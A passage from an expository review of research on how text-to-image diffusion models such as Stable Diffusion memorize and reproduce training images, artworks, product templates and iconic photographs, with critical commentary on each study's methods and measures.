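Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2025) showed in *Finding Dori* that switching off the neurons NeMo identifies for an image does not remove the image from the model. After NeMo had switched off those neurons, they started from the embeddings of the original prompt and adjusted them in 50 small steps to reduce the denoising error on that image. This changes the denoiser's input but not its parameters. They did the same with Wanda, a method that removes individual weights in other layers.

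An image counted as reproduced if at least one of ten seeds gave an SSCD score above 0.7:

| Model and images | Images reproduced with the original prompt | Images reproduced with adjusted embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| After NeMo, memorized images | 20% | 99% |
| After Wanda, memorized images | 0% | 72% |
| Original model, images not memorized | 0% | 0% |

Before either method, the original prompts reproduced 98% of the memorized images.

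The last row of the table matters because a sufficiently tailored input can produce any image (the toothpick problem). For images the model hadn't memorized, 50 steps of adjusting the embeddings made the outputs more similar to the originals (the average SSCD score rose from 0.17 to 0.48) but didn't reproduce them, so 50 steps weren't enough to put a whole picture into the embeddings. Reliably copying such images took more than 500 steps. With NeMo, by contrast, 73% of the memorized images reappeared after a single step.

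Kowalczuk and colleagues then tested whether a memorized image has a fixed location. They adjusted 100 sets of random embeddings until every set produced the same image, and the sets ended up no closer together than they began. The activity they caused in the denoiser also varied widely, about as much as it does across prompts that reproduce different images. As a result, NeMo and Wanda picked out different neurons or weights depending on which embeddings had produced the image.

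The neurons NeMo selected overlapped by more than 80% in most layers, partly because of how overlap was scored. In three of the seven layers, NeMo usually selected no neurons, and two empty sets counted as a perfect match. In the first layer, which contained most of the neurons it selected, the overlap was about 60%.

This is strong evidence that the neurons belong to one route from a prompt to an image, and that other routes remain when those neurons are off. It's weaker evidence that the image itself is spread throughout the network. The two methods choose neurons and weights by their activity, so we would expect them to choose different ones for different inputs, even if a later part of the denoiser always produced the image. But Wanda could erase the stored images only by removing so many weights that the model's other images got worse, while retraining the whole denoiser removed nearly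 all of the stored images.

Another experiment supports the distinction between a stored image and the prompt that leads to it. In *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models*, Sharma and Martiniani (2026) used Stable Diffusion 1.4 without a prompt, repeatedly adding noise to an image and removing it. The process sometimes settled on a memorized image for thousands of rounds.

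Switching off a few neurons hides the image without deleting it. The difference may not matter much for someone who can only type prompts, because the adjusted embeddings need not correspond to any text, and Kowalczuk and colleagues needed access to the model's parameters to find them. It is important for a model that anyone can download, because its parameters are available.

### Which findings apply to newer models

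Nearly all these experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.4, because it has the largest public collection of prompts known to reproduce training images. Kowalczuk and colleagues say they chose it for this reason, and note that newer models use more carefully selected training data with fewer duplicates. Kim and No point out that nobody had systematically examined Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX for memorization.

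Repeated end tokens have this effect only in models that pad prompts with them, which excludes even Stable Diffusion 2.1. The detailed attention patterns are also tied to the older design. Ren and colleagues found similar patterns in version 2.0, but the layers that show them most clearly, and the role of the start token, could easily differ in a model with a different text encoder or type of denoiser. The bright areas at the last step depend on an end token that summarizes the prompt.

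Kowalczuk and colleagues repeated their main test on Stable Diffusion 2.0. After pruning with NeMo, the original prompts reproduced 6% of the memorized images, down from 100%, but adjusted embeddings brought the share back to 100%. The failure of this kind of pruning is therefore not limited to version 1.4, though both models belong to the same family.

The guidance explanation is the most general because it depends on the guidance formula, not on how the text encoder works. Any diffusion model that uses this formula will amplify a link it has learned between a prompt and a training image. Kim and colleagues also tested the explanation on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and on Realistic Vision, a community model.

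## When a prompt shares only some words with a training caption

Most of the experiments so far used prompts copied from training captions, which few users would type. But the captions of a much-copied picture often share a few words, such as the artist's name and part of the title. A prompt with only those words can reproduce the picture, or something close to it.

### Key words shared by many captions

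*Memory Triggers* (Naseh, Roh and Houmansadr, 2023) tested this with paintings by Van Gogh, whose name appears in about 90,000 captions in LAION's collection of 400 million image-caption pairs. The researchers removed entries with dead links or very long captions, then grouped the remaining 70,000 images by the similarity of their CLIP embeddings. Most of the largest groups showed a single painting. In the group for *Almond Blossom*, about 1,800 captions contained "Van Gogh", 1,764 contained "almond" and 1,003 contained "blossoming", but the rest of the wording varied.

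The team had ChatGPT write prompts around these words and generated 500 images from each with Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table shows how many had a similarity to the original above 0.70, apparently measured with CLIP:

| Prompt | Images above 0.70 |
|---|---|
| "Van Gogh almond blossoming" | 87.2% |
| "Van Gogh's vision of almond trees blossoming in the early spring light" | 93% |
| A longer sentence about blossoming almond branches seen through Van Gogh's eyes | 90.4% |
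| A library with a Van Gogh book open at a painting of almond trees blossoming | 37% |
| Digital art that animates the life cycle of almond blossoming, with no painter named | 5.4% |

Rewording the prompt made little difference as long as the painting remained the subject. The library prompt has the same key words but describes a room and a book, so even an image with a perfect copy of the painting on the page might score below 0.70.

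The last prompt is harder to interpret. Of all captions with "almond" and "blossoming", whether or not they named the painter, about 52% belonged to groups of Van Gogh's works. If those two words alone determined the output, roughly half of the images should have resembled the painting. But the prompt also asks for digital art and animation, so the missing name may not explain the drop to 5.4%. The prompt "almond blossoming" would have been a better test.

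The painter's name mattered less for *The Starry Night*. "Van Gogh starry night" gave similar images 64.6% of the time, and "Under this starry night, my rubber wader plotted world domination" did so 35.6% of the time. A prompt about robots painting Van Gogh masterpieces during a power cut contained all the key words but gave similar images only 18.6% of the time. By contrast, only 2% of the images with "sunflowers" in their captions belong to groups of Van Gogh's paintings. Naseh and colleagues infer that a prompt for sunflowers needs his name to reproduce his work, but they report no sunflower prompt without it.

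These percentages measure resemblance rather than copying. CLIP scores mostly reflect subject and style, so a new picture of almond branches in Van Gogh's manner could score above the threshold. The team also set the threshold by hand for each painting (0.83 for *The Starry Night*), so the percentages can't be compared between paintings. The paper's figures for how closely each prompt matches a training caption are almost certainly wrong, because they are identical to four decimal places for different prompts about three different paintings.

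*EnTruth* (2024) provides better evidence that a shared word can replace a whole caption as the trigger for memorized content. It describes a way for a dataset's owner to detect whether someone has trained a model on the dataset. The owner adds images with a common layout and starts each of their captions with the same invented word. If the rest of the caption is always the same, the model may link the layout to the whole caption, and the invented word may not produce the layout in a new prompt. If a captioning model rewrites the rest for each image, only the invented word stays constant, and it works better in new prompts, though the model takes longer to memorize the layout.

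This complicates a 2023 result by Somepalli and colleagues, who reduced copying by giving repeated images 20 captions each. Varied captions slow memorization, but if they all include the title, they may also train the model to respond to the title in any sentence.

A word in a prompt can also make a model add an associated object without reproducing a particular training image. Naseh and colleagues found a US flag in 10% of about 1,000 training images with "astronaut" in the caption, even where the caption mentioned no flag. The flag appeared far more often in their generated images, ranging from 24% of those for a child astronaut riding a dog to 97.8% of those for an astronaut in a Russian spacesuit. However, they had fine-tuned the model on Midjourney images for this test, so some of the flags may have come from those images.

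### Artist names that stand for one work

Van Gogh's name alone doesn't identify a particular painting, because his largest group, *The Starry Night*, makes up only about 4% of the 70,000 images. Some other artists' names identify one painting almost as well as its title would.

In *Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models* (2024), Somepalli, Gupta and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion 2.1 the prompt "A painting in the style of" followed by an artist's name, without naming any work. For Warhol, the model always produced a version of the *Marilyn Diptych*, which repeats a portrait of Marilyn Monroe in rows. For Klimt, it produced *The Kiss* with every seed.

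Somepalli and colleagues made these observations by looking through the outputs. They didn't measure how close the images came to the originals, so a "version" could be anything from a near-copy to a loose variation. They attribute the results to memorization, which is plausible if one work dominates the images captioned with the artist's name, but they didn't count how often that happens. The work may not need to make up nearly all of those images, because classifier-free guidance tends to reduce the variety of a prompt's outputs.

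An artist's name in a prompt can also lead the model to draw that artist's usual subject. Given "A painting of a woman in the style of Thomas Kinkade", the model sometimes left out the woman and drew cottages, streams or gardens. Somepalli and colleagues compared how well the model imitated artists when it could choose the subject and when it had to paint a dog. The more alike an artist's paintings were, the more the imitation worsened when the subject was a dog (a correlation of 0.568). The style of Fra Angelico, who mostly painted religious scenes, transferred poorly, while Picasso's transferred well.

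They also tried prompts that named two artists, using SDXL Turbo, a later model. The style that Stable Diffusion 2.1 had imitated better when each artist was named alone usually prevailed, whichever name came first.

### Prompts in which one subject crowds out another

The same kind of competition occurs between subjects. In *Dominant vs. Dominated*, Jeong and Lee (2025) prompt Stable Diffusion 1.4 with "Neuschwanstein Castle coaster". The model draws the castle with every seed but rarely draws a coaster. Nearly all photographs of the castle in LAION show the same white walls and pointed towers in front of mountains, while the coasters vary in shape, colour and material. Jeong and Lee suspected that the subject with less varied training images dominates the output.

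To measure dominance, they had a model that can interpret images answer five yes-or-no questions about each subject. If *C*₁ and *C*₂ are the numbers of "yes" answers for the two subjects, the score is

dominance = C₁ · (5 − C₂) / 25 · 100

An image with five "yes" answers for the castle and one for the coaster scores 5 · 4 / 25 · 100 = 80. The score is 0 if the first subject is missing or both subjects are fully present.

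They then collected 300 LAION captions that pair an artist, landmark or character with an everyday object, keeping only those for which at least seven of ten images scored above 36. Because of this selection, the collection can't show how common dominance is. But 85% of the prompts also exceeded that score in SDXL and 67% in PixArt, so the problem isn't limited to the model used for selection.

In a controlled test, Jeong and Lee fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1 on photographs of Neuschwanstein, Machu Picchu and the Colosseum, giving each landmark an invented name such as "sks castle". For each landmark they made five sets of 120 images, ranging from a set of very similar images to a more varied one. They then combined the new names with other subjects in 100 prompts, reversing the order in half of them. In both models, dominance tended to rise as the training images became more alike.

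Variety therefore matters even when the number of images stays the same. However, the most uniform sets grouped images with a CLIP similarity of at least 0.95, and some of these were probably near-duplicates, so the experiment may partly measure the effect of repeating the same photograph.

One concept can dominate a picture without the model copying a training image. The model could omit the coaster every time but still draw the castle from a new angle. But training images of a famous painting vary extremely little, so adding a new subject to a prompt that includes the painting's title may barely change the picture.

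Cross-attention also links the two problems. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the word for the dominant subject received the most attention in certain layers at the first denoising step for 84% of the prompts, compared with 54% in version 2.1. Attention to the other word could also start strong and then fade. With the prompt "The Colosseum Rome Italy Carry-all Pouch", many regions of the image attended mainly to "pouch" at the start, but most no longer did after the first few steps.

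Jeong and Lee think dominance involves more of the network than copying does. Each cross-attention layer has several parallel units, called heads. Suppressing one well-chosen head stopped copying for 78% of 500 memorized prompts but ended dominance for only 45% of the 300 prompts in their collection. They judged success differently in the two cases, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

### Captions that differ in one word, images that differ in one region

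Product pictures from online shops are the clearest case of a few words retrieving part of an image. Print-on-demand shops print customers' or artists' designs on shirts, mugs and rugs. Their software places each design on the same stock photograph of the product, and only the design's name changes in the caption. A thousand designs might produce a thousand captions ending in "Round Metal Wall Art" and a thousand images that differ only where the design goes.

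The average that an ideal denoiser predicts explains why such images lead to template reproduction. Suppose that a prompt fits many pictures of one room with different carpets. Each picture *x*ᵢ is the sum of a fixed part *r*, the room, and a changing part *c*ᵢ, the carpet. With the weights *w*ᵢ from the earlier formula, the prediction is

x̂ = Σ wᵢ(r + cᵢ) / Σ wᵢ = r + Σ wᵢcᵢ / Σ wᵢ

The room appears in full whatever the weights are, and only the carpet is averaged. Any prompt that matches the whole group will therefore reproduce the room, even if it doesn't identify one training image. This fits Ren and colleagues' suggestion that the model overfits to the words such captions share and overlooks the ones that differ.

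Yarkoni, Sharif and Livni (2025), in *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts*, showed that a few ordinary words can be enough to reproduce part of a training image. They collected 108 product phrases from shopping sites, such as "unisex t-shirt", and put a simple description such as "Floral", "Galaxy" or "blue" in front of each. They generated 11,400 images with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and looked for outputs that matched outside the area of the design. They identified 67 templates, and 43 of the 108 phrases led to at least one.

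The prompt "Abstract Art Round Metal Wall Art" resembles the training caption "Designart 'Wide Pathway in Yellow Fall Forest' Landscape Photo Round Metal Wall Art". The prompt and the caption describe different designs, but the shared product phrase was enough to retrieve the template. In another case, "Abstract Art Unisex T-Shirt" produced a recognizable person who had modelled shirts for the shop Redbubble, even though the prompt, unlike "Ann Graham Lotz", didn't name anyone.

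Yarkoni and colleagues also found that phrases and templates don't match one to one. "Duvet cover", "comforter" and "throw blanket" share a set of templates, probably because shops show all three in the same bedroom. "Picnic blanket" and "beach towel" share templates because shops list them as options for one product. Some outputs combined parts of different templates, such as a tattoo from one photograph and hair from another.

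To test whether words that never accompanied a template can still make the model reproduce it, the team fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on pictures of coffee mugs with changing designs. When they asked for a tea cup, the model produced backgrounds with colours and textures from the mug pictures. With realistic mock-ups, though, the model blended and altered the templates instead of copying them exactly.

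Yarkoni and colleagues chose 35 short prompts containing their product phrases from two collections of real users' prompts, and 15 of these reproduced a template. One was "Walter White wall mural". Because they picked the prompts, this isn't an estimate of how often users get copies. The phrases that worked in version 1.4 produced fewer and less exact copies in Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX Schnell and Midjourney 6.1.

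### Shirts, rugs and the limits of counting copies

Hong, Oh and Sung (2024), in *MemBench*, found templates with a program that built prompts word by word, without starting from captions or product names. The program favoured words that increased the difference between the denoiser's predictions with and without the prompt. They then ran a reverse image search on the outputs. Stable Diffusion had reproduced a shirt still on sale and, for one commercial rug, all the layouts in the seller's pictures.

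The search often returned more than 100 web images with the same layout in different colours. Hong and colleagues suggest that these images explain why Stable Diffusion 2 still copies images after its developers removed duplicates. They say the developers looked for repeated web addresses, but each colour of a rug has its own address. Hong and colleagues didn't test this hypothesis by training a model without the repeated layouts.

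Their collection has 3,000 prompts for Stable Diffusion 1 but only 151 memorized images, counting images with the same layout as one. There are about 20 prompts per image partly because they saved 20 variations of each successful prompt. Still, the number of variations that worked shows that a prompt often doesn't need to match the training caption exactly.

Partial copies also make it harder to say which training image a model has copied. In *Demystifying Foreground-Background Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Di, Lu and colleagues (2026) separate the foreground and background of a generated image and a training image. They compare the whole images first, then the foregrounds, then the backgrounds, and stop at the first close match. Their similarity measure compares brightness, contrast and structure at several scales. On images they had labelled by hand, it distinguished whole copies from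 templates more accurately than SSCD (91% against 83%).

When the method was applied to Webster's 500 prompts, outputs from one prompt often matched several training images. With 20 outputs per prompt, a single prompt produced matches to as many as 17 different images. The prompts fell into groups with related wording, such as captions for Shaw Floors carpets.

Di and colleagues conclude that a single prompt can give access to many memorized images. For templates, there may be a simpler explanation. If 17 training images show the same room with different carpets, and the model has memorized only the room, each output will match the training image with the most similar carpet. The number of matched images would then reflect one memorized layout with varied carpets.

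Di and colleagues tested several methods that try to prevent copying by changing a model's parameters. Most of them eliminated over 90% of whole-image copies and much of the background copying, but copied foregrounds remained. Counting only whole-image copies would therefore make these methods seem more effective than they are.

### How many images a model needs to imitate a style

Unlike copying a picture, imitating a style doesn't require the output to match a particular image, but it does require the model to have seen enough different pictures to learn what they share. In *How Many Images Does It Take?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2025) estimated this number, which they call the imitation threshold.

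The researchers compared artists who already appear in the training data with different frequencies, because training many models, each with a different number of an artist's pictures, would be far too expensive. They chose 400 names for each of four groups (classical artists, modern artists, celebrities and politicians) and searched LAION's captions for them. Only about 60% of the images whose captions mentioned a name actually showed the person or the artist's work, so they used image recognition to discard the rest.

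For each name, they generated 1,000 images from five prompts and measured their similarity to the ten closest training images, using models specialized in faces or artistic style. They then sorted the names by number of training images and used a statistical method to find the point where the average similarity jumps:

| Model | Classical artists | Modern artists | Celebrities | Politicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
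| Early latent diffusion model | 416 | 412 | 626 | 449 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 | 304 | 208 | 399 | 284 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 302 | 212 | 371 | 302 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 330 | 292 | 617 | 385 |

Two checks support these estimates. A model fine-tuned on people and styles it hadn't seen needed about 250 images to imitate them, close to the 234 estimated for that model. An art expert who rated images in 20 styles agreed with the threshold in 95% of cases.

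Each threshold describes a group, so individual names can depart from it. The actress Thandiwe Newton seemed to be an exception, with a high similarity score but only 172 images. However, another 12,177 images had the earlier spelling "Thandie" in their captions, and the text encoder gives the two spellings almost the same embedding. The model imitated Cacee Cobb poorly even though she appears in 706 images. She is alone in only six of them, so the model probably couldn't learn which face belonged to her name.

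The thresholds are a poor guide to whether a model will copy a particular work. Verma and colleagues suggest that the thresholds could support copyright claims, reasoning that a model can't reproduce a person or style that appears less often than the threshold. That may be true of a style, but a model can memorize a single picture with a distinctive caption even if the training data contains no other images by the artist.

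A model can also copy a work by an artist who is far above the threshold. Verma and colleagues counted about 34,000 images for Klimt, more than 100 times the threshold for classical artists. To make copying less likely, they worded their prompts differently from training captions. But one of their five prompts was "A painting in the style of" plus the artist's name, the same wording that made Stable Diffusion 2.1 produce *The Kiss*. A copy of *The Kiss* would score very highly for Klimt's style, so a high score doesn't show whether the model has learned to paint like Klimt or has memorized his best-known painting.

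## Prompts that name famous artworks, album covers and films

In 2022, Somepalli and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 20 prompts that each gave a painting's title and artist, such as "The Persistence of Memory by Salvador Dali". The model often reproduced the known painting, with varying accuracy. They ordered six of the results from the most copied content to little more than a shared style, and *The Starry Night* and Klimt's *The Kiss* were the most copied.

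They also shortened the prompt "The Great Wave off Kanagawa by Katsushika Hokusai" down to "A painting of a Wave". Even the shortest version produced a wave shaped like the one in Hokusai's famous print, probably because the print is so common among pictures of painted waves.

Somepalli and colleagues picked these prompts by hand and judged the results by eye, so the test can't show how often a title reproduces the image it names. All 20 painting prompts also named the artist, so it is unclear how much the title contributed.

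### Measuring recognition and reuse

De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic used titles alone as prompts, and many more of them. They chose 767 works that Wikidata, the database that supports Wikipedia, links to more than 20 pages in different languages. The 374 still works are artworks and album covers in nearly equal numbers, plus about 25 news photographs. The other 393 are films, television series and animations. About half of the 767 works come from North America.

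Stable Diffusion 2.1, SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3, Flux Schnell and Google's Imagen 4 generated ten images from each title, using a different seed for each image.

The first measure, recognition, is the share of images that evoke the work. For each generated image *i*, the software computes *s*ᵢ, the cosine similarity between its CLIP embedding and that of a reference image. For *n* images,

recognition = (number of images with sᵢ > 0.7) / n

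De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic compared generated images of a still work with its picture on Wikidata. A film has no single defining picture, so they took the top 50 Google Images results for its title, kept those that resembled one another, and used the generated image's highest similarity to any of them.

They chose a similarity cut-off of 0.7 because reference images of the same work had an average similarity of about 0.85, and those of different works about 0.47. This cut-off kept 96% of true matches and fewer than 1% of false ones. Even so, an error rate of 1% per image would give about a 10% chance of at least one false match in ten images.

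A picture can evoke a work without copying it. The cover of Pink Floyd's *Atom Heart Mother* shows a cow in a field, and a picture of another cow in another field may still evoke it. Since the title doesn't mention a cow, a model that produces such a picture from the title must have learned to associate the title with cows, but it hasn't necessarily stored the photograph.

The second measure, visual reuse, applies only to images that pass the first test. The software cuts the generated image and the reference into 16 tiles each and compares the tiles using DINOv3, a model trained on images without captions. A generated tile counts as reused if its similarity to any reference tile is above 0.6, wherever the two tiles are:

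reuse = (number of reused tiles) / 16

An image that repeats Van Gogh's sky in four tiles and has a new village below would score 0.25. DINOv3 compares embeddings rather than pixels, so a tile can count as reused even if the text-to-image model has redrawn something very similar instead of copying it exactly.

Finally, they combined the two measures:

transformation = recognition × (1 − reuse)

If nine of ten images evoke a painting and their average reuse is 0.2, the painting scores 0.9 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.72. The score is low if few images evoke the painting or if they copy it closely.

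De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic checked both measures against their human ratings of 1,000 image pairs, all based on still works. The recognition test agreed with the majority of raters 91% of the time, but always answering "yes" would have been right about 79% of the time. That baseline is high because the software had already accepted 800 of the pairs. The published error rates imply that most raters saw the work in about 40 of the 200 images that the software had rejected. Reuse scores correlated fairly well with the raters' estimates overall (0.71).

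### How many titles produced a recognizable work

When comparing models, De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic counted a title as recognized if at least one of its ten images passed the test. The table gives the share of titles recognized and the average reuse in the images that passed:

| Model | Still works: recognized | Still works: reuse | Films and series: recognized | Films and series: reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
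| Flux Schnell | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.87 | 0.29 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.88 | 0.28 |
| SDXL | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.19 |
| Imagen 4 | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.82 | 0.21 |

Imagen 4's score of 0.62 means that 233 of the 374 still works appeared in recognizable form at least once. It is not the share of its images that were recognizable, and it doesn't show that any were copies. With three other image encoders in place of the original, Imagen 4 again scored highest for still works and Flux Schnell lowest, though Imagen 4's score varied between 0.57 and 0.65.

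Films and series were recognized more often, at 78% on average compared with 52% for still works. Part of this gap probably comes from the method, because an image generated for a film need only resemble one of up to 50 references, while an image generated for a painting has to match a single picture. The check with human raters didn't include films.

Works that a model reproduced recognizably more often also tended to have higher reuse scores (a correlation of 0.58 for still works), but there were many exceptions. All of Imagen 4's images for "Pillars of Creation", a Hubble telescope photograph of gas clouds, were recognizable, and nearly every tile matched the original. Stable Diffusion 3's images were also all recognizable, but their reuse score was only 0.27. For Edward Hopper's painting *Nighthawks*, Imagen 4 had a reuse score of 0.12 and SDXL had 0.81. Flux Schnell produced no recognizable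 image for either title. A model can therefore copy one famous work closely and redraw another, so its average reuse score is a poor predictor for a particular title.

Only 12% to 27% of recognized titles, depending on the model, had a transformation score above 0.8. A work that appears in only seven of ten images can't score that high, even if none of the images reuses anything, so the share of titles for which a model sometimes makes a new but recognizable version must be higher.

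### Changing the words of the title

To test how much the exact title matters, De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic used a language model to replace one word in the title with a synonym, so that "The Scream" became "The Shriek". They also used a multimodal model to describe each work without naming it. Its description of *The Scream* mentioned a figure on a bridge clutching its face under a sky of red and orange waves.

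The table shows how many of the still works recognized from their titles were also recognized from the new prompts:

| Model | Original title | Synonym | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flux Schnell | 150 | 18 | 41 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 183 | 49 | 41 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 200 | 23 | 25 |
| SDXL | 214 | 51 | 59 |
| Imagen 4 | 233 | 73 | 82 |

When prompts described the works instead of naming them, about two-thirds or more were no longer recognizable in each model's images. Films and series remained recognizable somewhat more often, at 25% to 46%. These counts suggest that recognition depended on the title's wording for most works, although De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic conclude that models often keep the iconic picture when the words change. When a work remained recognizable, its images reused less of the original.

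Chance may account for some of the losses. A work that appeared in only one of ten images might not appear in the next ten even if the prompt used the same title, and the paper doesn't include a repeat of the original prompts for comparison.

The results for descriptions are also harder to interpret than those for synonyms. Given a description, a model that had never been trained on *The Scream* could draw a figure clutching its face on a bridge, and CLIP might score the image as similar enough to pass. "The Shriek" doesn't describe the scene, so if that prompt produces a version of Munch's painting, it is better evidence that the model has linked the picture with more than one exact phrase. In every model, at least 11% of the works still passed when the prompt used a synonym, which suggests that some of these links extend to words with similar meanings.

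### Which titles work

De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic then looked for features that could explain why only some titles work. They did this only for Stable Diffusion 2.1, using LAION's collection of 400 million captioned images as a proxy for its training data.

One of the features was the uniqueness of the title, measured as the average difference between the title's CLIP embedding and the most similar caption embeddings in the collection. A title scores low if many captions resemble it, so this feature applies a measure of caption specificity to the prompt.

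The table shows how closely each feature's ranking of the works matched the ranking by recognition. A value of 1 means the same order, −1 the reverse order and 0 no relation:

| Feature | Still works | Films and series |
|---|---|---|
| Uniqueness of the title | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Year of creation | −0.63 | −0.10 |
| Predicted memorability of the image | 0.32 | 0.07 |
| Number of related images in the collection | 0.16 | 0.19 |
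| Concreteness of the title | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Number of Wikidata links | −0.12 | 0.16 |
| Uniqueness of the image | −0.05 | −0.02 |

A distinctive title made the model more likely to reproduce the image for both kinds of work. This fits the earlier experiments on captions, in which a phrase specific to one image was more likely to reproduce it.

Among still works, older ones did much better. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic suggest that famous old works have a stronger presence online because people have reproduced them so often. The type of work may also matter. The older works are nearly all paintings, while the albums are recent and often have everyday phrases as titles, such as *Wish You Were Here*. Because age, type and title uniqueness overlap, separate correlations can't show which makes the difference. Comparing paintings only with paintings would remove part of this problem.

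The weak correlation of 0.16 for the number of images doesn't show that repeating the picture itself has little effect. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic removed near-duplicates before counting, because Stable Diffusion 2.1's developers had also removed many duplicates. Their count therefore leaves out most plain copies but includes things like mugs and T-shirts with the picture on them.

The study was also unlikely to show much effect of popularity, because every work in it was famous enough to have more than 20 Wikidata links. Comparing famous works with obscure ones might give a very different figure.

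These are all correlations in one model, calculated with a substitute for its training data. To show that a distinctive title causes recognition, researchers would have to train models on the same pictures with more and less distinctive titles.

### Why "The Kiss" fails without Klimt's name

*The Kiss* appears frequently in LAION's collection, but Stable Diffusion 2.1 almost never produced a recognizable version of it from the title alone. The same was true of *Wish You Were Here* and Queen's album *A Night at the Opera*. All three titles had uniqueness scores below 0.1.

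"The Kiss" is also the name of a marble sculpture by Rodin and a painting by Francesco Hayez, and it resembles the captions of many photographs of couples. Suppose that 100,000 training images have captions about a kiss and 2,000 of them show Klimt's painting. If the model treats these captions alike, the painting has a weight of only 2% in the average that an ideal denoiser predicts at the first denoising step. If the prompt also names Klimt, and 90% of the images whose captions mention both Klimt and a kiss show this painting, its weight rises to 90% with the same number of copies in the training data.

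In 2022, Somepalli and colleagues tried 20 prompts, including "The kiss by Gustav Klimt", which produced one of the closest matches to an original. But their study differs from De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic's in more than the artist's name. It used Stable Diffusion 1.4, which has a different text encoder and was trained on data with more duplicates. Somepalli and colleagues also judged a displayed example by eye, while De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic applied a fixed cut-off to ten images. Either difference could explain part of the contrast in results.

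In the later experiment with artists' names, Somepalli, Gupta and colleagues asked version 2.1 for a painting in Klimt's style and got *The Kiss* with every seed. Version 2.1 can therefore produce the painting, so it most likely failed with the title because the words "The Kiss" don't lead to it. A direct test would run the title with and without Klimt's name on one model, using the same seeds and the same measure.

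Stable Diffusion 2.1 didn't produce a recognizable version of 51% of the still works, but it might draw some of them if the prompt named the artist.

### The dispute over iconic photographs

By contrast, van Noord and Garcia (2025) concluded in *The Iconicity of the Generated Image* that famous news photographs have no obvious influence on the generative process. They studied 26 such photographs, all of which are in LAION-5B, including Dorothea Lange's *Migrant Mother*, the flag-raising on Iwo Jima and the man facing a column of tanks near Tiananmen Square.

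The researchers prompted Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 3.5 with each photograph's name, with "A photograph of" followed by the name, and with a description of the scene. Each prompt produced 50 images per model, for a total of 7,800.

First, they used an attribution method, which estimates which images in a database influenced a generated one. It had been trained on variants made from known images. They gave it the images from version 3.5 and a database of one million pictures plus the 26 photographs. When the prompt was the name, the method gave the right photograph an influence score of at least 1% in only 8 of 26 cases. Adding "A photograph of" did not change the total, but descriptions raised it to 18.

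These scores are weak evidence of whether a photograph influenced a generated image, because the method doesn't retrain the model without the photograph to see what changes. It linked one generated image to a photograph with the same subject but a different composition, which van Noord and Garcia attribute to similar meaning. A high score may therefore reflect a shared subject, and a low score doesn't rule out influence.

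Second, they compared CLIP embeddings. Images generated from the name had an average similarity to the photograph of 0.64 in version 1.4 and 0.65 in version 3.5. Descriptions raised both figures to about 0.74. The top Google Images results for the names averaged 0.76, because they too included book covers and other related pictures.

An average similarity of 0.64 can hide good matches. If four of ten images have a similarity of 0.85 and the other six have 0.50, the average is 0.64. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic chose to count images above a cut-off for this reason, and their measure would give the photograph a recognition score of 0.4.

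Van Noord and Garcia also searched LAION-5B for the names and found images with an average similarity of 0.67 to the photographs. They consider it surprising that the models don't reproduce the icons better, given how many similar images the search returned. But the names lead to a mixture of pictures even in the training collection, and the models' images were nearly as similar to the photographs, at 0.64, as that mixture was.

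Eight volunteers looked at images from version 3.5 and said whether they recognized the picture each was based on. They said yes for 13% of the images generated from names and 26% of those generated from descriptions. The results varied widely between photographs. When the prompt was the name, 86% recognized the man on the moon, but nobody recognized the tank man or the sailor kissing a woman in Times Square. When the prompt was a description, 71% recognized the tank man and 83% the kiss.

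The volunteers were 25 to 30 years old and did not see the originals at this stage, so to answer yes they had to know the photograph already and recall it from a single generated version. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic's raters had a much easier task because they saw the original next to the generated image, so the 13% and the 0.40 to 0.62 measure different things.

The names explain many of the failures. "Falling man", "Situation room" and "Hijacked airplane" are ordinary phrases, much like "The Kiss". Prompts with "tank" or "soldier" mostly produced images that looked like cartoons or video games. "Guerrillero heroico", the name of Alberto Korda's portrait of Che Guevara, didn't produce a recognizable Guevara, but a description that included his name did. For *Migrant Mother*, the word "migrant" never produced a white woman like the one Lange photographed.

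How the photographs look doesn't seem to explain the pattern. In *The Computational Memorability of Iconic Images*, Saleh and van Noord had used a neural network to predict how well people would remember each of the same 26 photographs after one viewing. Most scored below typical newspaper images. *Migrant Mother* had the third-highest score, but none of the volunteers recognized the images generated for it, while the man on the moon had only the sixth-highest. This differs from the correlation of 0.32 that De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic found, though 26 photographs are too few to settle the question.

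An informal test suggests that at least one model can produce a recognizable version of *Migrant Mother*. For PetaPixel's *I Recreated the Most Iconic Photos of All Time With AI* (2024), a journalist asked Midjourney for a migrant mother looking into the distance with two children hiding their faces and added the year 1936. The result closely resembled Lange's photograph. But a long description of the Beatles' *Abbey Road* cover failed, as did a prompt with the title of Cartier-Bresson's *Behind the Gare Saint-Lazare*. The journalist chose the best of Midjourney's four images each time, so the test doesn't show how often such prompts work.

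The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions do. News photographs make up only about 3% of De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic's titles, so their results mostly concern other kinds of work. Even in those results, the models failed with 38% to 60% of the still works. Both studies found that some famous images are easy to reproduce and many aren't, and that the wording of the prompt matters a great deal.

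The broader claim about influence goes further than the evidence from the photographs. Van Noord and Garcia tested only whether prompts aimed at the 26 icons could retrieve them, not whether *Migrant Mother* affects how a model draws poverty when the prompt doesn't refer to the photograph. Their results do show that appearing often on the web isn't enough to make a photograph easy to retrieve by name.

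### Cultural knowledge and copying

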